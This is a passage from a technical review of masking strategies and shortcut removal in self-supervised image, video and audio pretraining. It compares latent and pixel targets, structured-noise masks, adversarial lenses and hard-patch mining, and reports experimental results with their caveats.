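In the table, accuracy varies by 25 points with latent targets and by only 7 with pixel targets. This difference fits how I-JEPA produces its targets. The target encoder is a slowly updated copy of the encoder, so if the encoder's features record mainly the colour and texture of each patch, the targets do too. If a hidden patch has visible neighbours, the predictor can get close to its target by blending their features. The loss is then low, so training does little to improve the encoder's features. A network can't make pixels easier to predict in this way.

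Blending works in feature space. Xie and Alanwar took features from a trained DINO network and estimated those of each hidden patch by averaging the features of the four nearest visible patches, weighted by distance. With random masks, this average was slightly closer to the true features than the output of a trained transformer (a similarity of 0.68 against 0.67). With masks made of four blocks, the transformer did better, at 0.57 against 0.51.

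A more direct test keeps the targets fixed. Xie and Alanwar froze the target encoder from a finished run with four blocks and trained new networks to predict its features. All the networks in this table ran on the same kind of hardware.

| Target | Random patches | Four blocks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly updated copy of the encoder | 42.1% | 61.2% | 19.1 |
| Frozen encoder | 67.3% | 68.8% | 1.5 |

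The researchers had decided in advance that a gap of 8 points or less would support their explanation and a gap of 15 or more would count against it. The network trained with random patches had the easier task, with a final loss of 0.116 against 0.161 for blocks, but its features were nearly as good as those of the network trained with blocks. An easy task therefore does little harm if the targets already contain useful information.

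The frozen encoder had learned from block masks, so the mask still mattered at that earlier stage. A useful test would replace it with an encoder trained with scattered patches. Its targets should be easy to interpolate, and Xie and Alanwar expect part of the gap to return, but they have not tested this. With two runs per mask, the true gap could also be several points larger than 1.5.

Mixed masks give further support. When a quarter of the photographs had random masks and the rest had four blocks, accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 58.4% for a weighted average of the two pure versions. The two figures should have been close if the masks acted independently. One likely reason for the shortfall is that all photographs share a target encoder, so those with easy masks pull its features towards low-level detail, which makes the other targets easier too. This might also explain one of the worst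 results in I-JEPA's ablation, where accuracy fell from 54.2% to 19.2% when the blocks could vary from 7.5% to 20% of the image, which mixes easy and hard masks.

A hard mask alone does not guarantee good features, because the network can still collapse instead of learning about content. The theory assumes that the stopped gradient and the slowly updated copy prevent this collapse.

### Do masked autoencoders really prefer scattered patches?

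These results remove much of the apparent conflict between the two methods. Xie and Alanwar's pixel-predicting networks also scored higher with four blocks (59.8%) than with random patches (55.1%) when both masks hid the same number of patches. The original recipe, which hides a random 75% of patches, scored 58.5%, only 1.3 points below the blocks. The best block and random-patch results from He and colleagues were similarly close, because blocks worked much better when they hid only half the image.

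Scattered masks can therefore work for pixels if they hide enough of the image, because neighbouring holes then merge into larger ones. Masking small squares creates these larger holes more efficiently. On a large grid with a 75% masking ratio, hiding 2 by 2 squares of patches raises $\nu$ from about 0.08 to about 0.20.

Lihe Yang and colleagues found that such squares improved their masked autoencoder. They also tried predicting the pixels of several large blocks, as I-JEPA does with features, but found no further improvement.

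However, He and colleagues saw a loss of almost 10 points with large blocks, which is more than the whole range for pixel targets in Xie and Alanwar's table. Pixel prediction is evidently less sensitive to the arrangement of the mask only while enough of the image remains visible.

### Enough visible patches nearby

Hiding whole quarters of the image scored 7 points lower than hiding four blocks when the targets were latent, so larger holes are not always better. Xie and Alanwar think that many targets in the hidden quarters were too far from any visible patch, which made predicting them guesswork. They measure this by the share of targets with a visible patch among their eight neighbours.

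Accuracy was highest when the targets were split into a few blocks. With 92 targets in total, it was 62.9% for one block, between 64.3% and 65.3% for two to four, and then fell steadily to 49.1% for twelve. Many targets in a single large block are too far from the visible input to predict, while twelve small blocks are easy to fill by interpolation.

The total amount of hidden content matters as well as its share. A single block of 40 targets and four blocks with 92 targets have almost the same score (0.184 and 0.180), but accuracy was 46.6% with the single block and 64.3% with the four. Multiplying each score by the number of targets gives 7.4 and 16.6, which matches the results better. Seven of the 22 versions had a product of at least 13.5 and at least 35% of their targets next to a visible patch, and they averaged 63.5% accuracy. The three with enough hidden content but too few visible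 neighbours averaged 59.6%, and the twelve with enough visible neighbours but too little hidden content averaged 46.3%. Xie and Alanwar chose both thresholds after seeing these results, so this comparison does not test the theory.

Very large masks also caused problems in work on robot control. *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (2026) reports that V-JEPA's masks, which covered about 90% of each frame, made training unstable on videos of a simulated walking figure. Reducing the coverage to about 50% was one of two changes made to stop the collapse. The suggested reason is that the larger masks often removed the parts of the scene needed to predict the rest.

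### Holes in space and time

In video, a model can also copy from another frame. Xie and Alanwar trained a small V-JEPA-type network on UCF101, a dataset of short human-action clips, hiding 50% or 90% of the 1,568 tokens. "Distant targets" are hidden tokens at least three tokens from any visible one, in space or time.

| What the program hides | Accuracy, 50% hidden | Accuracy, 90% hidden | Distant targets, 90% hidden |
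|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 38.1% | 40.6% | 0.1% |
| New blocks at each time step | 39.4% | 40.3% | 5.5% |
| The same four blocks throughout | 41.7% | 36.2% | 30.5% |
| Whole frames | 33.7% | 31.3% | 53.5% |

Removing whole frames gave the worst result at both masking ratios, even though it leaves the largest possible spatial hole. At 50%, an algorithm that copied the nearest visible frame restored whole frames more accurately than it restored any other mask. At 90%, more than half the targets were far from anything visible. Tong and colleagues thought whole-frame masks were too easy, while Feichtenhofer and colleagues thought they were too hard. Both may therefore be right, depending on how much of the clip is missing.

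The four-block mask went from best to below average as the masking ratio rose from 50% to 90%. At 50%, the main risk is that the model copies from the visible half of the clip, but at 90% every mask hides so much that the main risk is targets the model cannot predict. However, the first three masks differ at 50% by only about as much as repeated runs do, so only the failure of whole-frame masks is clear at that ratio.

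In a final experiment, Xie and Alanwar moved a few visible tokens. V-JEPA's standard masks hide either several small blocks (63% of the tokens) or two large ones (81%) throughout the clip. With these masks, the network's accuracy was 36.0%. When 100 randomly chosen tokens inside the hidden blocks were made visible, accuracy rose to 48.7%, and the share of distant targets fell from 55% to 0.2%. Accuracy was 44.3% with 50 such tokens and 47.3% with 200.

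The extra tokens seem to help because of where they are. Removing visible tokens at random, until only 349 or 102 remained, left accuracy at 36.4%, so the visible tokens outside the blocks contributed little. Scattering tokens sparsely inside the blocks gave almost every target a visible token nearby and still left most of each block hidden.

### How far the evidence reaches

All of these experiments used small networks and one dataset each for images and video, and most versions had only two runs. The same image model could also score up to 4 points differently on two kinds of processor, so Xie and Alanwar compared image models only within one kind. They did not trace the cause of the difference.

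The video results may also not carry over to larger models. V-JEPA's blocks scored slightly lower than random tubes here, but V-JEPA's developers had found blocks better at a much larger scale. Adding 100 visible tokens might help a large network less, or not at all.

A brain imaging paper offers some independent support for the general idea. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) warns that a model predicting latent targets can easily interpolate between nearby regions, because anatomy is so regular. Masks made of blocks of several sizes gave more stable training and better results than V-JEPA 2's masks. They may have helped by making interpolation harder, but the improvement could have other causes.

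### Masks made from filtered noise

Hinojosa, Liu and Ghanem (2024), in *ColorMAE*, approached the problem without any theory of what interpolation can recover. Their program gives each patch a random number, filters the resulting noise, and hides 75% of the patches according to their filtered values. Blurring the noise produces large clumps of hidden patches, called red noise. Removing the blurred part leaves blue noise, which spreads the visible patches evenly. Green noise lies in between and comes from subtracting a strong blur from a weak one:

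$$N_{\text{green}}=G_{\sigma_1}*W-G_{\sigma_2}*W,\qquad \sigma_1<\sigma_2,$$

where $W$ is the original noise and $G_\sigma*W$ is the same noise after a blur of width $\sigma$. This gives clumps of medium size. The program prepares the noise in advance, so the masks add almost nothing to the cost of training.

The table shows results for masked autoencoders trained for 800 passes over ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The segmentation score measures how well a network labels every pixel of a scene.

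| Noise | Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (evenly spread) | lowest | 83.0% | 44.8 |
| Unfiltered | second lowest | 83.2% | 46.5 |
| Green (medium clumps) | second highest | 83.6% | 49.2 |
| Red (large clumps) | highest | 82.4% | 44.8 |

Medium clumps gave the best features, and their loss was neither the lowest nor the highest. This agrees with Zhenda Xie and colleagues' distance measure and with the two requirements that Xie and Alanwar describe. The advantage is modest. It was 0.4 points in classification, and in segmentation it shrank from 2.7 points to 1.8 when both networks trained for twice as long.

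*Structured-Noise Masked Modeling for Video, Audio and Beyond* (Bhowmik, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to video clips, using masks with clumps that change shape gradually from frame to frame. On Something-Something, these green-noise masks raised VideoMAE's accuracy from 69.6% to 70.8%. In a smaller test, drawing a separate green mask for each frame helped much less, so the gradual change seems to matter.

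### Sound behaves differently

Bhowmik and colleagues compared the same colours of noise on sound by training masked autoencoders on spectrograms. The scores for recognising sounds in AudioSet, a large collection of labelled clips, were 36.5 for blue noise, 36.4 for green, 36.1 for unfiltered noise and 35.5 for red. A version of blue noise that keeps the visible patches farther apart scored 36.8. The gaps are small, but red noise, with its large clumps, again did worst, and green noise, with its medium clumps, lost the clear lead it had on images and video.

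Xie and Alanwar's theory also failed on spectrograms. They trained a separate network with each of eight masks and tested each network on 50 classes of everyday sounds. The best mask, which combined strips of time with a band of frequencies, scored 67.1%. Random patches came second with 64.3%, although they hid the least unrecoverable content. Four blocks scored 52.6%.

Changing the mask's shape does little to prevent copying along the time axis, probably because about 71% of the large-scale variation in these spectrograms came from long-lasting patterns that span every frequency, such as a steady hum or hiss. An algorithm that copies these patterns across time can restore much the same amount under any of the masks.

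## Can training find and remove shortcuts by itself?

Doersch and colleagues found the colour fringes by inspecting features, and most later remedies also began with someone suspecting a particular cue. Training might automate this search. A network usually learns the easiest way to solve its task first, so a second, adversarial network trained to make the task harder should disrupt whatever the first depends on most. MPL-MAE used such an adversary against a known leak in its position codes, but an adversary that can alter the whole input might also find shortcuts nobody suspected.

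### A lens in front of the network

Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, placed a small network called a lens in front of the network they were pretraining. The lens $L$ receives a photograph $x$ and outputs a slightly altered version, $L(x)$. The main network $F$ then has to solve its pretraining task on the altered version. The two networks train together with different losses:

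$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}=\sum_i \ell\big(F(L(x_i)),\,y_i\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}}=-\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_i\lVert x_i-L(x_i)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct answer to the pretraining task and $\ell$ is the error on one image. $F$ learns to lower the task loss. The lens lowers its own loss by raising the task loss, but the last term, a reconstruction penalty, adds to the lens's loss for every pixel it changes. Without this penalty, the lens could paint the whole image grey. In a variant tested on tasks with a fixed set of answers, the lens pushes $F$ towards the answer to which $F$ currently gives the lowest probability.

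The first experiments tested the lens on shortcuts deliberately added to the images. In the rotation task, $F$ must tell whether an image is upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A small arrow in the corner of each CIFAR-10 image showed the answer. A linear classifier trained on the resulting features reached only 17.8% accuracy, compared with 81.8% after pretraining without the arrow. With the arrow present, the lens raised accuracy to 76.8%. When the shortcut was a shift between the colour channels, the lens raised accuracy from 19.3% to 73.5%.

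They then used ordinary photographs and four pretraining tasks: rotation, matching altered copies of the same image (exemplar), Doersch and colleagues' patch-position task, and working out the order of nine shuffled patches (jigsaw). None of these tasks is reconstruction, and the only reconstruction error in the method is the penalty on the lens. The table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers on ImageNet and on Places205, a collection of scenes. "Adversarial noise" is a standard method that perturbs each image using the gradient of the task loss.

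| Pretraining task | ImageNet, no lens | ImageNet, adversarial noise | ImageNet, lens | Places205, no lens | Places205, lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 46.6% | 48.1% | 48.6% | 39.2% | 40.6% |
| Exemplar | 43.7% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 41.2% | 42.4% |
| Patch position | 40.2% | 41.9% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Jigsaw | 37.2% | 39.3% | 40.9% | 39.0% | 40.9% |

The lens helped every time, but much less than it did with planted cues. The reported scores are the best across five values of $\lambda$, which slightly favours the lens over the baseline.

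### What the lens removes

Subtracting $L(x)$ from $x$ shows what the lens changed. For the patch-position task, the lens altered the colour fringes along edges, the same cue that Doersch and colleagues found by hand. For the jigsaw task, it changed colours near the edges of the image, which suggests that $F$ had been matching colours across patch borders. For rotation, it hid watermarks, but also the eyes, noses and feet of animals.

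A dog's eyes make it easy to tell which way up a photograph is, and also help identify the dog. Minderer and colleagues therefore define a shortcut only by how easily it solves the pretraining task. They don't assume that removing it is safe, so they join the features of the altered image to those of the original before training a classifier. Most of the ImageNet gain, 1.1 to 3.6 points, remained when they used only the altered image.

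On ImageNet, SimCLR's linear-probing accuracy was 68.9% without the lens and lower at every lens strength tested. It fell further the more the lens could change the images. The lens mostly blurred the images and weakened their colours, which SimCLR's hand-designed changes to the images already do. The features learned with the lens still raised the average score on 19 other tasks from 48.8 to 51.5. The score for natural photographs fell by 1.1 points, while the score for tasks about the structure of a scene rose by 6.4. The lens apparently removed information that helps with some tasks and interferes with others.

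*Localized Shortcut Removal* (Müller, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) adapted the lens to classifiers trained on labels. One part of the lens marks where to change the image, and another paints the replacement. The penalty applies only when the marked area exceeds a set share of the image. When a coloured dot in CIFAR-10 training images revealed the class, the lens raised accuracy on clean test images from 28.5% to 70.5%, close to the 75.1% for a classifier trained without dots. It also recovered most of the accuracy lost to a logo on photographs of geese and pelicans (51.9% to 74.1%). A watermark across the whole photograph was harder to remove, and accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 61.0%, where guessing gives 50%.

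Training also tended to oscillate. Once the lens had removed a cue, the classifier stopped using it, so the lens stopped removing it and the cue returned. Müller and colleagues reduced the oscillation by also showing the classifier the unaltered image. The best limit on the marked area was 2.5% of the image, about the size of the dot, and much higher limits let the lens damage the rest of the image. So the method works best when someone already knows roughly how large the shortcut is.

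These results may not carry over to masked autoencoders. Photographs are smooth almost everywhere, so a lens can't remove the smoothness with a small local change. Pixel targets also make it easy for the lens to raise the loss in a way that teaches the main network nothing. Suppose the lens alters the image before masking, and the altered pixels become the target. If the lens adds unpredictable speckle with mean square $\delta^2$ per pixel, the reconstruction loss rises by about $\delta^2$ and the penalty by $\lambda\delta^2$. If both are measured on the same scale, adding speckle improves the lens's objective whenever $\lambda$ is below 1.

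### Hiding the patches with the highest predicted loss

An adversary can also make reconstruction harder by choosing the mask. *Selective Masking based Self-Supervised Learning for Image Semantic Segmentation* does this in stages. For each image, the model trained in the previous stage restores five randomly masked versions. The program adds up the errors for each patch and masks the half of the patches with the highest totals.

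Wang, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrap Masked Visual Modeling via Hard Patches Mining*, avoid these extra reconstructions by training a second decoder to predict the loss of each patch. The decoder only has to learn which patches are harder than others, because the losses themselves shrink during training. For every pair of hidden patches in which patch $i$ had the higher loss, its own loss includes

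$$-\log\sigma(\hat\ell_i-\hat\ell_j),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $\hat\ell_i$ and $\hat\ell_j$ are the predicted scores. If these are 2 and 0, the term is 0.13. If they are the wrong way round, it is 2.13.

At each step, a slowly updated copy of the model examines the whole image and ranks its patches by predicted loss. The program hides some of the top-ranked patches and chooses the rest of the mask at random. The share chosen by rank is

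$$\alpha_t=\alpha_0+\frac{t}{T}(\alpha_T-\alpha_0),$$

where $t$ is the current pass over the data and $T$ the total number of passes. In the standard schedule, $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.5. With 147 of 196 patches hidden, the mask is fully random at the start. Halfway through, about 37 of its patches come from the ranking, and at the end about half do. Starting with random masks matters because a high loss early in training may only indicate rich texture.

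The table gives fine-tuned ImageNet accuracy for a base-size network after 200 passes.

| Share of the mask chosen by predicted loss | 50% hidden | 75% hidden | 90% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.36% | 82.49% | 82.48% |
| Rising from none to half | 82.56% | 82.95% | 82.66% |
| Rising from none to all | – | 82.67% | – |
| All, throughout training | 82.19% | 81.40% | 80.59% |

Some guidance raised accuracy by up to half a point, but always hiding the hardest patches was worse than choosing at random. With 90% of patches masked, it left the network slightly less accurate than one trained from random weights (80.9%). The hardest patches often cover the main object, so hiding them left almost only background visible, and Haochen Wang and colleagues think the task then made no sense. This fits the earlier evidence that harder masks can give worse features and that targets need visible context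 nearby. Hiding the easiest patches instead also lowered accuracy slightly, to 82.36%.

Part of the method's gain comes from training the model to predict its own losses, rather than from the masks. An ordinary masked autoencoder reached 82.23%, and adding loss prediction with random masks raised this to 82.49%. On Something-Something videos, loss prediction alone raised accuracy from 66.9% to 67.6%, and guided masks added another 0.4 points. Guided masks also had only a small advantage over random masks after long training: 71.3% against 70.8% on Something-Something, and 81.6% against 81.5% on Kinetics. These comparisons match the number of passes over the data, not the amount of computation. Each pass takes more computation with guided masks because the slowly updated copy processes the whole image, while the main encoder processes only the visible patches.

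### Hard to predict or impossible to predict?

A patch can have a high loss because the model has not yet learned to predict it, or because the patch is inherently unpredictable. Suppose a patch of gravel has a loss of 0.82 and the lowest possible loss is 0.80. For a dog's eye, the figures are 0.60 and 0.20. Ranking by loss puts the gravel first, although the model can improve by only 0.02 on the gravel and by 0.40 on the eye. Ranking by the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss would be better, but the lowest possible loss is unknown for real images.

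Haochen Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fine noise can give a meaningless patch a high pixel loss. To test whether hard patches were still informative, they trained classifiers from scratch on half of each image's patches. Accuracy was 79.8% with the patches of highest predicted loss, 79.1% with random patches and 78.7% with the patches of lowest predicted loss. Hard patches therefore contain only slightly more information about the class on average.

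They also replaced the pixel targets with features from trained networks, which should contain less noise. If noise had been misleading the ranking, guided masks should have helped more with these targets. Guided masks added 0.46 points with pixels, 0.55 with features from DINO, and 0.27 with features from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. The cleaner targets therefore showed no clear benefit.

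A similar problem arises outside pretraining. *Multiple Instance Learning Framework with Masked Hard Instance Mining* (2025) trains classifiers on microscope images of tissue while hiding the regions that are easiest for them to use. It warns that this may hide all the key information and turn into "error instance mining". To reduce this risk, it hides less as training goes on and chooses at random among the easiest regions. Removing these measures lowered performance. The guided masks clearly outperformed random ones, but the classifiers had labels to learn from.

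### Masks from an adversary

In *Adversarial Masking for Self-Supervised Learning*, Shi, Siddharth and colleagues (2022) train a network to draw the masks. In their method, ADIOS, an encoder learns to give a masked image the same features as an unmasked view of it, instead of reconstructing pixels. The masking network learns to make those features differ. Shi and colleagues expected it to cover whole objects or parts, because a partly covered object is easy to infer from nearby pixels.

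The masking network divides each image among $N$ masks, usually four or six. The two networks train on

$$\min_{\mathcal I}\max_{\mathcal M}\ \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\mathcal L^{(n)}-\lambda p_n\big),\qquad p_n=\frac{1}{\sin(\pi a_n)},$$

where $\mathcal I$ is the encoder, $\mathcal M$ the masking network, $\mathcal L^{(n)}$ the encoder's loss with mask $n$, and $a_n$ the average value of that mask over the image. The penalty $p_n$ prevents the masking network from winning by covering everything. It is 1 when $a_n$ is one half, about 3 at 10%, and about 32 at 1% or 99%.

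The researchers added ADIOS to three methods that compare views of an image: SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL. The table gives their average linear-probing accuracy on small versions of ImageNet-100 photographs and on STL-10.

| Mask | ImageNet-100, small | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 84.7% |
| ADIOS | 59.2% | 86.0% |
| Random, 75% hidden | 43.7% | 78.4% |
| Random blocks, 30% hidden | 46.4% | 80.7% |

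Random masks did much worse than no mask, the opposite of their effect in a masked autoencoder, so this comparison is weak evidence about which masks are best for reconstruction. The average for ADIOS also combines very different results for different methods. On the ImageNet photographs, ADIOS added 5.1 points to BYOL but less than one point each to SimCLR and SimSiam. A version that needs less computation, because it uses only one of the $N$ masks at each step, raised BYOL from 74.3% to 80.8% on full-size photographs and lowered SimCLR from 77.5% to 76.1%.

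A test on computer-drawn scenes, where the exact outline of every object is known, gives better evidence that the position of the mask matters. A classifier's score for identifying the objects' shapes and colours was 0.401 with masks that followed the true outlines, 0.385 with ADIOS, and 0.359 without masks. Masks that followed outlines from a different scene hid the same area on average, but gave a score of only 0.360.

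The full method needs $N$ passes through the encoder at each step, and Shi and colleagues did not test it on all of ImageNet. *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) applies a similar idea to reconstruction but uses no separate adversary. It groups patches by the model's own features, which already separate objects early in training, and uses the groups to hide the main object entirely.

### Texture and a second objective

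Some researchers add a second objective that makes a known shortcut less useful, instead of searching for unknown ones. In *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning*, Fu, Dong and Meng (2025) were concerned that masked autoencoders rely on texture. They pretrained one on ImageNet-100 for 1,600 passes and tested its features on ordinary photographs and on versions repainted in the style of other images. Linear-probing accuracy was 70.3% on the photographs and 12.6% on the repainted versions. Accuracy on the repainted versions had peaked at 13.2% after 1,000 passes, and they conclude that longer training replaced general features with texture.

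The gap overstates the role of texture, because repainting also makes objects harder to recognise. A second network, pretrained on repainted images, reached only 26.2% on them but 44.7% on ordinary photographs. The decline after 1,000 passes is only 0.7 points. The second network also declined late in training, on both kinds of image, so growing dependence on ordinary textures may not be the cause. The results do show that the first network's features transfer poorly to images with unfamiliar textures.

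Their method, HyGDL, combines reconstruction with a discriminative objective, meaning one that compares features instead of restoring the input. One encoder receives a repainted image and a slowly updated copy receives the original. The total loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{self}}+\lambda_1\lVert\bar z_s-\bar z_t\rVert^2+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{cross}},$$

where $\bar z_s$ and $\bar z_t$ are the two sets of features, scaled to length 1. The middle term rewards features that stay the same when the style changes. HyGDL treats the direction that the two sets share as content and whatever is perpendicular to it as style. The decoder receives the features of the visible patches together with the style, and must restore the original image ($\mathcal L_{\text{self}}$) and the repainted one ($\mathcal L_{\text{cross}}$). In principle, this frees the encoder's patch features from having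 to carry texture.

Fu and colleagues tested HyGDL on PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained networks on three styles and tested them on the fourth. HyGDL averaged 58.1%, compared with 52.7% for a masked autoencoder that also trained on repainted images. Accuracy fell to 51.8% without the comparison of features and to 37.7% without reconstruction. Fu and colleagues call the comparison the most critical part, but in their results, removing reconstruction lowered accuracy more. Two pairs of supposedly different variants have identical scores for every style, so some entries in their tables may be errors.

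The benefit depended on the source of the styles used for repainting. When the styles came from photographs or cartoons instead of art, a slightly simpler version of HyGDL fell from 56.9% to about 50.4%, below the masked autoencoder with repainting. The method also did poorly when much of the pretraining data consisted of sparse line drawings, and it took about 40% more computing time than a masked autoencoder. HyGDL may also leak information about the hidden patches to the decoder, because it computes the style from the complete image and passes it to the decoder. The experiments did not test for this.

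### Guided masks against random ones

Guided masks are hard to compare fairly with random ones because they often come with extra networks, losses and computation. In *Does Attention-Guided Masking Really Help Object Discovery in Object-Centric Learning?*, Tao, Han and colleagues (2026) changed only which patches were hidden. Their model summarises a picture in a few lists of numbers called slots, each meant to describe one object, and uses the slots to restore masked features. The guided version is more likely to hide patches that the model firmly assigns to one slot, or whose slot is uncertain when the decoder restores them. Both versions draw the number of visible patches by the same rule.

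The guided masks made the model worse at separating foreground objects in 14 of 18 comparisons (six datasets with three runs each). Its score fell by 6.2 points on one set of synthetic images and 4.0 on VOC, a set of ordinary photographs. Scores that include the background rose by 17.4 points on VOC and 14.8 on COCO, another set of photographs, apparently because the model got better at separating objects from their surroundings. Tao and colleagues suggest that guidance helps when the model's attention already follows the objects, and otherwise reinforces its mistakes. Their model starts from a trained DINO encoder, so the experiment did not test pretraining from scratch. Jiannan Yang and colleagues had also found no consistent gain for molecules from masks chosen by a learned network.

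Random masks also vary, while a program that always hides the highest-ranked patches tends to hide the same parts of an image on every pass. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* separates the benefit of masking from the benefit of drawing a new mask each time. Networks learned better features with changing masks than with one fixed mask per image, but the difference was clear only without random cropping and flipping, which also vary the task. Some of the damage in Haochen Wang and colleagues' hardest setting may therefore come from repetition, but their experiments can't separate this from the effect of difficulty.

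Varying the masking ratio changes the difficulty with much less computation, because it doesn't need a second network to choose the masks. *Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations* hides random patches and draws the ratio at random from a fixed range. Its linear theory predicts that strong and weak patterns in the data are learned best at different ratios, so a mixture should help a model learn both. In experiments on images, text, DNA and gene activity in single cells, this method outperformed both a fixed ratio and several more complicated masking schemes.
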